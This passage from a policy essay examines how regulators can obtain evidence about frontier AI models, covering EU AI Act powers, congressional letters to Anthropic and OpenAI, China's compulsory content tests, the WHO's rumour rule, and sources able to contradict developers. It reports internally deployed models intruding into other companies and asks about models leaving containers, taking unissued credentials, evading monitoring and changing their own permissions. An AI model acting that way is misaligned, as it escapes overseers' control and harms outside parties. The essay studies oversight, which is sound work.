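Outside China, the European Union has the broadest powers to compel developers of frontier models. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel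 of independent scientists. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or recall a model.

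These powers are better than voluntary testing because the AI Office can choose what to test and then run the test. However, they are only a few months old and have almost no track record. They also may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could argue that the AI Office had no right to examine it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, but a company could argue that the exemption covers this duty too.

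### Questions from Congress

American legislators have relied mostly on letters. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic 17 questions about its models' intrusions into other companies. In the tenth, they asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had left its authorised container, obtained credentials nobody had issued to it, evaded monitoring or changed its own permissions. They also asked how many of these events Anthropic had disclosed to any government, any affected party or the public.

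Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the company had failed to answer most of the questions fully, had withheld the logs and had not addressed the tenth question. He also asked which models and what period its first search of test runs had covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic later published some of what he had asked for, including the fourth intrusion and the results of its reruns.

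Casar (2026) was not satisfied with OpenAI's reply either, and complained in a parallel letter that it pointed to the company's own talk, blog post and technical reports and to METR and Redwood's study. A legislator whose question is answered with published documents learns nothing independent of the company.

The tenth question was the most useful because answering it required a number about internal models, where outsiders have the least evidence. Casar couldn't force an answer, since his party was in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, was better placed to get answers. He opened an investigation on 9 September and told OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide documents by 1 October, according to the Deccan Chronicle. He objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report on the attack.

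Committee chairs do subpoena AI companies. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Sam Altman about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments on speech rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports. Casar's party won both houses in November 2026 and will run the committees from January. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) had predicted that a Democratic majority would investigate private companies heavily.

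A subpoena could get Casar the logs, though perhaps not quickly. A company can dispute its scope for months, and if the company still refuses to hand over the logs, the House must either sue or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, which the department may decline to do. A subpoena could therefore help establish what happened last summer, but it would be too slow if a model is dangerous now.

### What China's compulsory tests measure

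Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register the model and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues write that the criteria include upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination and respecting individual rights. A 2025 national standard covers 31 categories of risk, mostly concerning content, fairness and reliability.

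Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 told providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, sample at least 1,000 and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. A model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Providers could run these tests themselves. The tests measure what a model will say rather than what it can do, so a model with exceptional hacking skill could pass easily if it declined to discuss hacking.

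Chinese organizations also test models for dangerous abilities, but outside the registration system. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported testing 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

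The Chinese state could probably get a developer's test results if it asked, because its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Its officials therefore have less trouble than American ones in obtaining evidence they know about. But they still have to know that a test took place. Registration covers only services for the public, so a company does not have to register a model it uses only for its own research.

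### How the World Health Organization acts on rumours

Governments have hidden disease outbreaks for much the same reasons that a developer might hide a test result, and health officials have designed a rule for that situation. When SARS began spreading in southern China in November 2002, international rules required countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Reports of a strange pneumonia reached foreign health experts through the internet, but China didn't officially notify the WHO of the outbreak until February 2003.

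The International Health Regulations of 2005 widened countries' duty to report so that it covers any event that might be an international public health emergency. Article 9 also lets the WHO consider reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists or other governments. Before acting on one, the WHO must consult the country concerned and try to get the report verified. The country has 24 hours to give an initial reply and whatever information it has. If it refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is grave enough. The WHO's director-general has the final say on whether an emergency exists, after advice from a committee of experts, and the affected country can't veto the decision.

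The outbreak in Wuhan was a hard test of the rule. On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a public notice about pneumonia cases from the city's health commission and reports on a disease-tracking website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The WHO had known within hours that something was wrong, but it depended on China for further evidence, above all on whether the disease was spreading between people. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that it was, and the WHO declared an emergency ten days later. In 2021 an independent panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information without a government's prior approval and send investigators at short notice.

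An AI regulator could copy the useful parts of this rule. It could accept a report from anyone, ask the developer to respond within 24 hours, and warn other agencies or companies if no adequate answer came. Asking first helps because many rumours are wrong, and the developer may be able to show that quickly. The WHO has to ask because its members are sovereign states, but a government can pass a law that lets it search a company when it doubts the company's answer.

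AI developers would also find it easier to hide an emergency than governments do to hide an outbreak. A virus crosses borders, and foreign hospitals can take samples from travellers, whereas an internal model may never leave the company's servers. A regulator might therefore never hear even a rumour of the problem.

### Preparing before the crisis

Barnett's paper explains why a government can't wait for a crisis before it starts looking. By the time governments want to restrain AI, he argues, they may no longer be able to, because chips have spread too widely, training has become too cheap or somebody has already built a catastrophically dangerous model. Building such a model is nearly irreversible, because training leaves many copies of its weights and nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Officials who learn of the model after training have therefore missed the easiest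 time to control it.

He adds that nobody can identify these points of no return in advance, so governments should act before the evidence is clear. He wants them to locate stocks of chips, protect whistleblowers, and require reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware. He suggests outside audits, resident inspectors and interviews with staff as further options.

A weakness of this argument is that if nobody can recognise the point of no return, people can always warn that it is near, whether or not it is. Barnett's institute also favours halting advanced AI development, and he designed much of his plan to keep a ban on large training runs possible. He concedes that the plan is less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty.

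The case for gathering information early doesn't depend on wanting a ban, however. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending public money on the ability to regulate later, including powers to gather information and secure channels for whistleblowers. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems optimistic for compulsory testing, which they also consider, but plausible for chip records and a staffed telephone line. An agency set up during an emergency would have to hire experts, obtain legal powers and learn what normal data look like while the danger grew. Most of Barnett's measures would still rely on developers for evidence. Chip tracking is the main exception, but it can't by itself show what a model can do.

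### Evidence that can contradict a developer

A source is most useful to officials if it can prove a company wrong. Some sources can do this without the company's cooperation, but others only give officials a reason to question the company.

| Source | What it could disprove | Where it only prompts a question |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with documents | A denial that the company has an alarming result | When the employee has only heard about the result |
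| Logs from victims or public websites | A claim that no model has left its test environment | When the traces don't identify the developer |
| Tests of public and open-weight models | A claim that no model has a certain ability, or that only one does | What unreleased models can do |
| Chip and electricity records | A boast of more training than the hardware allows | How the company used the hardware |
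| A rival's warning | Claims about a public model, if officials can repeat the test | Anything about internal models |
| Intelligence | Potentially any claim, though officials may be unable to say how they know | When nobody can interpret a fragment |
| An EU evaluation | Claims about a model on the European market | Models that stay inside the company |
| A letter from Congress | Nothing by itself | Everything, until a committee obtains documents |

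Compulsory questions and these independent sources are much more useful together, because officials can use the sources to disprove a statement only if it is specific. Anthropic could leave Casar's tenth question unanswered and so make no claim that an employee or a website's owner could disprove. If a law had required it to give a number, a single undisclosed case would have shown that the number was wrong.
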